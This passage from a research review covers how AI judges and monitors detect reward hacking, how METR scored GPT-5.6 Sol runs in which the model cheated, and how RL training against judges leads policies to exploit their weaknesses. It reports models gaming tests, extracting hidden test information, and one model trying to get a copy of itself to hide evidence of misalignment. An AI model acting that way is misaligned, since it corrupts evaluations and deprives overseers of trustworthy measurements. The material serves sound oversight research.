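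Judges also seem to do worse on more complex work. Over all problems, the GPT-5 judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of other attempts. Gabor and colleagues compare this with results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which monitored GPT-5 on more complicated tasks. METR's miss rate was the same, but its false-alarm rate was 4.6%. *ImpossibleBench* found judges substantially less accurate on the larger programs in SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

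### Long transcripts and hacks that depend on meaning

Judges that read whole coding sessions did much worse in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts averaging about 26 turns, and 268 of them contain a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually, without obvious giveaways. It also wrote honest sessions that take some effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the transcripts, and about 81% passed.

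The main measure, which the paper calls the Detection Rate, is a macro-F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a hack:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for hacks and the F1 score for honest transcripts. If half the transcripts were hacks, labeling each one by coin toss would give a macro-F1 of about 0.50.

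GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a macro-F1 of 0.45 when it read each transcript alone and 0.63 when it read transcripts in groups. The paper sometimes describes the second figure as 63% of all hacks detected, which is not what macro-F1 measures. On TRACE's mix of transcripts, a judge that never raised a false alarm would score 0.45 by catching 32 of the 268 hacks and 0.63 by catching 94. Other combinations of errors could give the same scores, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly to this example on single transcripts. It was right whenever it flagged a hack, but it flagged very few.

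A judge that reads several transcripts together can compare a suspicious session with ordinary ones. Judges improved sharply when they read five transcripts at a time instead of one, and improved less when the group grew from five to ten. They also did better when 90% of the group was honest than when 25% was. The method would therefore probably help less if most of an evaluator's agents had adopted the same trick.

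Deshpande and colleagues also report a Match Rate, which scores whether a judge identified the right kind of hack in the transcripts where it correctly detected one. Judges scored between 0.6 and 0.95 for mechanical hacks, such as modifying a test or special-casing its inputs, but between 0.0 and 0.4 for hacks that depend on meaning, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. Even when judges correctly flagged a hack of the second type, they often gave the wrong reason. The Match Rate doesn't measure how many hacks the judges missed.

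A mechanical hack usually leaves evidence in the code. A test that compares a value with itself, for example, can never fail, whatever the agent intended. But reading a file or searching the web may be legitimate or a hack, depending on what the user allowed and what the agent did with the result. To tell the difference, the judge has to keep track of the task's purpose over many turns.

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each judge to find errors in its reasoning. Some judges treated the user's acceptance of the work as proof that it was honest. Some excused an agent because it openly described its shortcut, and others dismissed a sham implementation as poor engineering. Successful judges tended to quote specific lines of code and work out what those lines would do. People did well on both mechanical hacks and hacks that depend on meaning.

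A larger comparison suggests that judges' accuracy depends heavily on the type of transcript. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 5,021 responses from six datasets, including TRACE and METR's set of agent runs, MALT. The two most accurate judges were right on more than 93% of the responses. But on TRACE and MALT, which contain multi-turn tool use, the four strongest judges with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that length, task type and labelling method also differed between these two groups of datasets, so the drop may have several causes.

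Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right on difficult cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled some difficult runs, many of them chosen because the judges disagreed. Each judge matched the human verdict on 19 of the 25 runs with clear labels. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those 25, but in five of the 23 they both made the same mistake. Because these runs were chosen for their difficulty, they tell us little about how often the judges are wrong on ordinary runs.

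The judge's error rates in EvilGenie and TRACE differ so much partly because its task was so different. In EvilGenie, the judge read one short file, and the few hacks had arisen without prompting. In TRACE, it read long sessions that a capable model had written to be hard to classify. Most agent work probably falls between the two, so neither set of error rates applies directly to a new stack.

### Measuring each layer's contribution

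Afoud and Wu (*VReAct*, 2026) complain that systems mix coded checks with judges and report only the combined effect, so nobody can tell what each part contributes or whether it is worth running. EvilGenie is a partial exception, but it measured detection after the run ended. Afoud and Wu wanted to know how often each kind of check makes an agent correct its work during the run.

A pilot study compared five versions of an agent built on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The agent had to use a search tool to answer questions that required four linked facts. Two versions had no checks, and two had only coded checks, which tested for problems like an empty answer or a person's name where the question asked for a place. The fifth added AI judges, which examined only work that had passed the coded checks.

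The versions without checks never answered a question. Every run continued until it reached a step limit or the model provider's limit. The best version, which had coded checks and no planning stage, answered eight of ten questions correctly and declined the other two. The ten were five questions asked twice, and the second pass repeated the first exactly, so the score is effectively four out of five.

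| Kind of check | Rejections | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Coded checks | 24 | 8 |
| Judges | 3 | 1 |

A correction here means that the agent changed its answer after a rejection and the new answer passed, though it could still be wrong. One in three rejections led to a correction, for both coded checks and judges. Judges produced fewer corrections in total, partly because only one version had them.

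Afoud and Wu point out a more serious problem with the comparison. Every version with coded checks also had controls on the agent's loop, including one that blocked identical repeated actions. The unchecked agents often failed by calling the same tool repeatedly, so this control alone might explain much of the improvement. With only five questions and 47 runs, the pilot cannot separate the effect of the checks from that of the loop controls.

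The judges were also at a disadvantage because they used the same small model as the agent, and the agent never gave a confident wrong answer, the kind of error judges are most needed to catch. Such answers appeared in exploratory runs with larger models, and the judge rejected some that had passed every coded check. These failures were ordinary errors, so the pilot provides little evidence about misaligned behaviour.

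In one case from the main study, the judge caught an agent submitting a placeholder instead of an answer, which all seven coded answer checks had missed. Afoud and Wu found that three lines of code were enough to catch the same mistake in future. They recommend running a judge while developing the system, writing coded checks for the mistakes it repeatedly catches, and keeping the judge for problems that code cannot express.

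### How a verdict of cheating changes a measurement

After detecting a hack, evaluators still have to decide how to score the run. METR faced this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work.

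METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it runs the model six times on each task. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human completion time, and finds the completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

In this evaluation, automatic scoring determines whether the model completed the task, while language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may involve reward hacking. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. A run in which the model cheated normally counts as a failure, even if its output passed the automatic scoring.

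METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

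METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The rows differ only in how the same model behaviour was scored, yet the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. One reason is that the suite has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so rescoring a few long runs can change the estimate a lot. Excluding runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

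METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks, which rules out the two higher ones. The lowest could be too high, because any undetected cheating counts as a success, or too low, because the model might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks it cheated on. METR had to rely on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

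METR has since published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people much longer. With more long tasks, an estimate should depend less on a handful of runs, but evaluators will still have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated.

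### Agents with no practice at avoiding the judge

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

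A fall in warning signs is therefore hard to interpret. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another safety organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor. The model may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

The detection rates from EvilGenie, TRACE and METR cannot settle such questions, because the agents had not been trained against the judges that checked them. The rates may not hold once a judge's verdict becomes part of the training reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training.

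## How selection and training find a judge's weaknesses

A judge's false-pass rate is the share of bad outputs that it passed in testing. That rate no longer applies once a person or a training algorithm selects outputs because they passed, since any bad outputs left are ones the judge wrongly passed. This selection happens on a small scale when an agent retries until its work passes, and on a much larger scale when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts.

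### Retrying until something passes

In the earlier worked example, a gate with a working judge accepted 12 of 200 bad runs, or 6%. If an agent makes 20 bad attempts at a task and each has an independent 6% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.06)²⁰ ≈ 71%

Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because they tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons. For example, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 128 problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts at each would give at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Based on the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

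False passes probably cluster on certain tasks too. On MATH-500, another set of mathematical problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Suppose bad attempts pass 60% of the time on one task in ten and never on the others, which still averages 6%. Twenty attempts would then produce at least one false pass on about 10% of tasks instead of 71%. But an agent that reads the reasons for each rejection and adjusts its next attempt may get false passes more often than these calculations suggest.

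Someone who relies on the stack also needs to know whether the attempt that finally passes is good. Iyengar gives a formula for *N* independent attempts at one task, where *a* is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all:

probability of ending with a correct output = (*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

With enough attempts, at least one will almost certainly pass, and the probability levels off at *a* ÷ *s*. That ceiling depends heavily on how difficult the task is. The next table shows the ceiling for the gate from the worked example, which accepts 85.5% of good runs and 6% of bad ones.

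| Agent's true success rate on the task | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing attempt is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.7% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 22% |
| 5% | 10.0 | 57% |

The stack's error rates are the same in all three rows, so a long series of rejections before a pass is a reason to distrust the pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming problems. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and false passes were more common on the hard ones that remained. If a false pass does enough harm relative to the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts can be zero. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that accepted answers in mathematical reasoning were also more often wrong when they took more attempts to obtain. AI judges that rechecked those answers underestimated the problem.

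Asking the judge several times about each attempt and taking a majority vote may increase the share of accepted outputs that are bad. Voting raises the acceptance rate of any output that the judge accepts more than half the time, including bad ones. Suppose it raises the acceptance rate of good outputs from 90% to 99% and of bad outputs from 20% to 25%. The rate for good outputs grows by a tenth and the rate for bad outputs by a quarter, so a larger share of the accepted outputs is bad. Iyengar found that real judges had this problem on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

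### Picking the highest score

A developer can keep the highest-scoring of several attempts, as Kwok and colleagues did, instead of stopping at the first one that passes. The judge then has to distinguish between attempts at the same task, and the usual accuracy figures may be a poor measure of that ability.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But picking the response it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect selector would have. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help to choose between responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and about two-thirds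 of the comparisons were ties.

Judges have similar trouble with agents' work. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 judges on research agents' transcripts and reports. Each judge scored the originals and copies with a single planted error. For errors in tool use, the best judge scored the original higher in 54.5% of cases. No judge reached 50% on errors in the agent's reasoning or its final report. Ties counted as failures, so these results are not necessarily worse than guessing, but a judge that gives two runs the same score doesn't help choose between them.

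The winning score is also likely to be too high, because the top attempt often owes its position partly to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of this effect for AI systems that try out several changes and keep the best-scoring one:

expected overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores, *h*² is the share of their variance that reflects real quality, and *κ* is how many standard deviations the top score is expected to be above the average. For 16 attempts with bell-shaped scores, *κ* is about 1.77. If *σ* is 10 points and *h*² is 0.5, the top attempt scores about 17.7 points above average but is only about 8.8 points better in real quality.

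This formula treats the judge's errors as random noise. The effect can be much larger if the judge consistently favours a certain kind of bad output. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and then judged them without seeing the tests. With one solution per problem, the share it approved was 20 percentage points above the share that passed the hidden tests. When it picked its favourite of 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points. The share of selected solutions that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%. A judge almost five times larger still had a gap of 37.8 points.

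### When the model changes too

Selection only chooses among outputs that the model already produces. Reinforcement learning also changes the model, known as the *policy*, so that it produces rewarded responses more often. If the judge rewards a bad kind of answer, the next batch may contain more of it, and the judge would then be scoring a different mix of outputs from the one used to measure its error rate.

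Zhou measured this shift in a model with 4 billion parameters. The model answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer answers the judge had accepted over answers the judge had rejected. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The false-pass rate rose from 65% to 91%. On a smaller set of questions, Zhou applied the original, unchanged judge to answers from before and after training and found almost the same rise, so the judge's error rate had risen because the answers had changed.

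The new answers also misled judges that were not used in training. A Gemma judge's false-pass rate rose from 76% to 92%, and a Llama judge's from 48% to 57%. When Zhou trained the model against a panel that required three judges from different families to agree, the panel's false-pass rate rose from 41% to 73%. False-pass rates did not rise like this when the reward came from comparing answers with the correct ones, which is good evidence that training on the judge's verdicts caused the increase.

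Zhou deliberately left the judge a lot of room for error by suppressing the model's written reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy low. When the model could reason, it was right far more often, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. A repeat with a Gemma policy produced exploitation in only three of five runs, where the judge's acceptance rate rose without any gain in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation.

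### How GRPO turns a verdict into training

Most of the studies that follow use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Like the training method in *TinyV*, it compares several responses to the same prompt. It gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

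Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at the rounding fix. Seven fail, and the eighth special-cases the three tested amounts, but the judge wrongly passes it. Rewards are 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354. The special-cased fix gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.354, or about 2.47. A correct fix would have received the same advantage, because the calculation uses only the verdicts.

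| Accepted responses out of eight | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

If five other attempts had actually repaired the function, the special-cased fix would have been one of six accepted responses, with an advantage of 0.54. An accepted exploit therefore influences training far more when the policy rarely succeeds legitimately.

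### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Some earlier research found that models could learn well from quite unreliable rewards, but it mostly simulated a faulty checker by flipping verdicts at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on a property of the question or response. A policy can't learn to cause a random error, because nothing in its response affects the chance of one. But if a checker wrongly accepts every answer that contains a particular word, the policy can learn to use that word.

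The experimenters used sums with several decimal numbers, which code can check perfectly. They deliberately added errors to the checker and trained two models with it for 500 steps. The models' accuracy was 20.6% and 16.2% before training. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sums after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
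| Accepts half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

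Random errors mostly slowed training, although OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The models could often learn to avoid systematic false fails. For example, when the checker rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. Systematic false passes did much more lasting damage.

The two words had different effects because the models learned different habits along with them. The polite word usually came before sensible working, so the models learned to use it and kept some of their arithmetic. Their accuracy stopped improving once almost every response earned a reward, because the rewards then differed too little to learn from. With the name of the programming language, the models learned to write something that looked like code and then give an arbitrary number. Training rewarded this habit,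 and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

Whether a policy learns a bad habit also depends on how often the policy already shows it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases, including two that appeared in responses of about the same below-average quality. One occurred in 12.8% of responses at the start, and accuracy fell to about 2%. The other occurred in 5.9%, and the model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy. An instruction-tuned model that never mentioned the programming language was unaffected by that flaw because it never received the undeserved reward.

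A checker's initial error rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm it will do. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it let fewer wrong answers through at the start. The harm also depends on how reliably an exploit works. When the word that caused the collapse earned a reward only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

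These patterns held across three repetitions and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but they come from artificial errors in a single arithmetic task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead examined existing weaknesses in a set of programming tests. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the weak tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out tests, and false passes did not increase over 800 steps. A real flaw may therefore do little harm if the policy cannot easily produce the outputs that trigger it.

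### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in one number. A policy can learn a flawed pattern only if it produces the pattern and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's *exposure* as the expected number of rewarded responses with that pattern in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

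One study tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which pattern a policy will exploit first. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, worked on math problems with whole-number answers. Its only reward was the verdict of a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Earlier research had identified 14 kinds of content-free or misleading answers that such judges sometimes accept.

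On its own, the policy produced these answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too few for training to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught it to produce them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them replaced by each pattern. They made three versions, rotating the percentages so that each pattern appeared at every level. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how often a judge accepted it. They measured both rates before training began.

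The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges:

- Four judges each graded the three seeded policies on both hard and easy problems, which gave 24 runs.
- Three further judges, held back to see whether the findings carried over, graded the same policies on hard problems in nine runs.
- Three control runs on hard problems used a policy that had not been taught the patterns.

A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and passed the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed that high for two evaluations in a row.

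The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-pass rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy had produced it. That first pattern had the highest false-pass rate in only six of the 12 runs and was the one produced most often in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure. The policy exploited no patterns in the control runs.

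A judge's overall accuracy would have been a misleading guide to how easily policies could exploit it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it came from, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted some of the misleading answers far more often than the original did.

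The false-pass rates were still almost as good as exposure at separating the patterns that policies exploited from those they didn't. Exposure mainly helped predict which pattern they exploited first. The evidence is also narrower than 12 successes may suggest, because each of the 12 runs started from one of only three seeded policies.

### A worked exposure calculation

Six more runs separated the two factors more clearly. In each run, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the patterns so that the policy produced one more often and the judge accepted the other more often. Each training step had 256 responses, eight for each of 32 prompts. In one run, the numbers for the two misleading answers, here called A and B, were as follows.

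| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Share accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 |
| B | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 |

The policy exploited pattern A first, at step 60, within the range that Lyu and colleagues had predicted. An evaluator who tested only the judge would have worried more about B. Exposure also correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in the other five runs.

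It does not predict what happens later. When the policy uses pattern A in most of its responses, an average response has about a 61% chance of acceptance. Pattern B has a 90% chance, so it now earns a positive advantage on average and can replace A if the policy still produces it. In a second run with the same two patterns, B began to spread 20 steps after A and had replaced it by the end. In the run shown in the table, B had already disappeared from the policy's responses, so A remained. The judge's false-pass rate may therefore matter more late in training than at the start.

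In a stack with a gate, the acceptance rate in this calculation should be the share of responses with the pattern that pass every layer. A pattern that a coded check always catches has zero exposure, no matter how often the judge would accept it.

### The effect of hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 main runs, all on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. No policy exploited a pattern on the easy problems, which the original policy had solved in five to seven of eight. How easily the judges were fooled does not explain the difference, because early in training they accepted 14.7% of the misleading and content-free answers on both sets.

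The difference fits how GRPO calculates advantages. The more vulnerable judges accepted about 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Pattern A from the worked example would also have gained little or nothing on easy problems, because the judge would have accepted an ordinary response about as often. Lyu and colleagues note that the two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

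### Blocking one pattern

A developer who discovers an exploit usually adds a rule against it. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions and then repeated four of the runs with one pattern blocked. Exposure predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs, while the judge's false-pass rates predicted it in none.

In two runs, blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which pattern the policy exploited first, because the policy had been exploiting a different one. In the other two, blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first led it to exploit another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. One of these was the run in which exposure had predicted the wrong pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's responses in general, so producing it gave the policy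 little advantage.

These four runs suggest that a developer should recalculate exposure after each repair, since blocking the worst pattern may just shift exploitation to the next one. They can't show how many repairs a real system would need.

### How far the evidence reaches

The main weakness of the exposure experiments is that Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy its bad habits. At their natural frequency, these patterns would have had an exposure at least 70 times lower than that of any pattern the policy exploited first. With a larger policy, a longer training run or a different kind of task, the policy might exploit habits it wasn't taught, but the experiments did not test this. They also used one small policy and a list of known patterns, and an evaluator can't calculate the exposure of a pattern nobody has thought to look for.

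Wider research has similar gaps. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey covers work up to September 2026. Some researchers have trained models against rubric judges, but the survey found no studies that trained a model against checks on agents' work. Two of the conditions that favour exploitation may well be common when judges check agents' work, because honest success is rare on hard agent tasks and judges make more mistakes on long transcripts. It is not known how often agents would produce work that exploits those mistakes.

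## What happens to quality when a rubric judge supplies the reward

Most of the training experiments so far used questions with known answers, so researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. Open-ended work has no answer key. To train a model to answer medical questions, for example, developers may write a separate rubric for each question and use the judge's weighted score as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high score on such a rubric can mislead for two reasons.

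*Judge error* occurs when the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. *Rubric error* occurs when the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters or gives it too little weight. One criterion in the study requires an answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. If the judge accepts an answer that says only that blood volume rises, it makes a judge error. If an answer meets every criterion but adds a false claim that no criterion covers, it still gets full marks because of a rubric error.

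Two comparisons separate judge error from rubric error. Having better judges grade the same answers with the same rubric exposes judge error. Asking those judges to compare answers with each other, first using the rubric and then without it, exposes rubric error.

### A weak training judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. In each field, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. As a reference, they used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

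The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one, and asked how many of these new credits the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one weighted 5, the exploitation rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%.

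| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate is imperfect evidence, because answers vary between checkpoints and a borderline criterion can gain credit by chance. Once a model stops improving, these chance gains make up more of the new credits, so the rate could rise even if the model learned no new ways to exploit the judge. The overall scores are stronger evidence. With the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended at 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing. The model improved at first, but its later gains in the training judge's score were mostly credits that the panel would not have given.

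When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policy models (14 and 32 billion parameters), the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. But they ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as each panel member did. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, which supports the comparison between the two training judges.

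HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides a further check. GPT-4.1 graded each checkpoint's answers to the same 1,000 conversations. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain (the paper says 25%, but its scores don't support that figure). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

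### How the judges misread criteria

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. A language model described why each one was wrong, and another sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples below are invented answers to the criterion about blood in pregnancy.

| Misjudgement | Share of wrong credits | Example of an answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
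| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | It says plasma increases more than red cell mass but not that this dilutes the blood |
| The judge infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | It says mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason |
| The answer is on the right topic but makes a different claim | 29.4% | It says total blood volume rises |

The judges' instructions already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion to get credit for it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have increasingly exploited the same general leniency rather than moving from one loophole to another.

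The judges assessed the whole rubric in one call, which Pan and colleagues found less accurate than a separate call for each criterion. That difference probably explains little here, because separate calls changed the agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points on the expert-graded medical answers.

### A warning sign without a panel

Three frontier models are expensive to consult at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that uses only the policy. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how much probability the same policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric:

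gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write by default what it would write if shown the rubric. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, this happened in mid-training, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because the ideal it measures against is an answer written to the rubric.

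### Judges with one planted bias

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single known bias in each training run:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a particular habit in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four habits were using certain words, using a certain layout, ending with a kind phrase, and praising the answer. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the bonus for each habit on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. They marked the start of exploitation as the training step where the rewards had diverged from the rubric scores and the habit had become common among top-scoring answers.

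| Training data | Habit that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Kind phrases | Never | – | – |
| HealthBench | Kind phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
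| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Layout | Never | – | – |

The odds ratio divides the odds that a successful answer shows the habit by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. In both datasets, the policy exploited habits with higher ratios sooner. This may be because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a habit that often accompanies good work spreads even before the bonus has much effect. With only six runs, the relationship is tentative. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited habits were too rare in their settings for the policy to discover in time, which would fit the idea that exposure matters.

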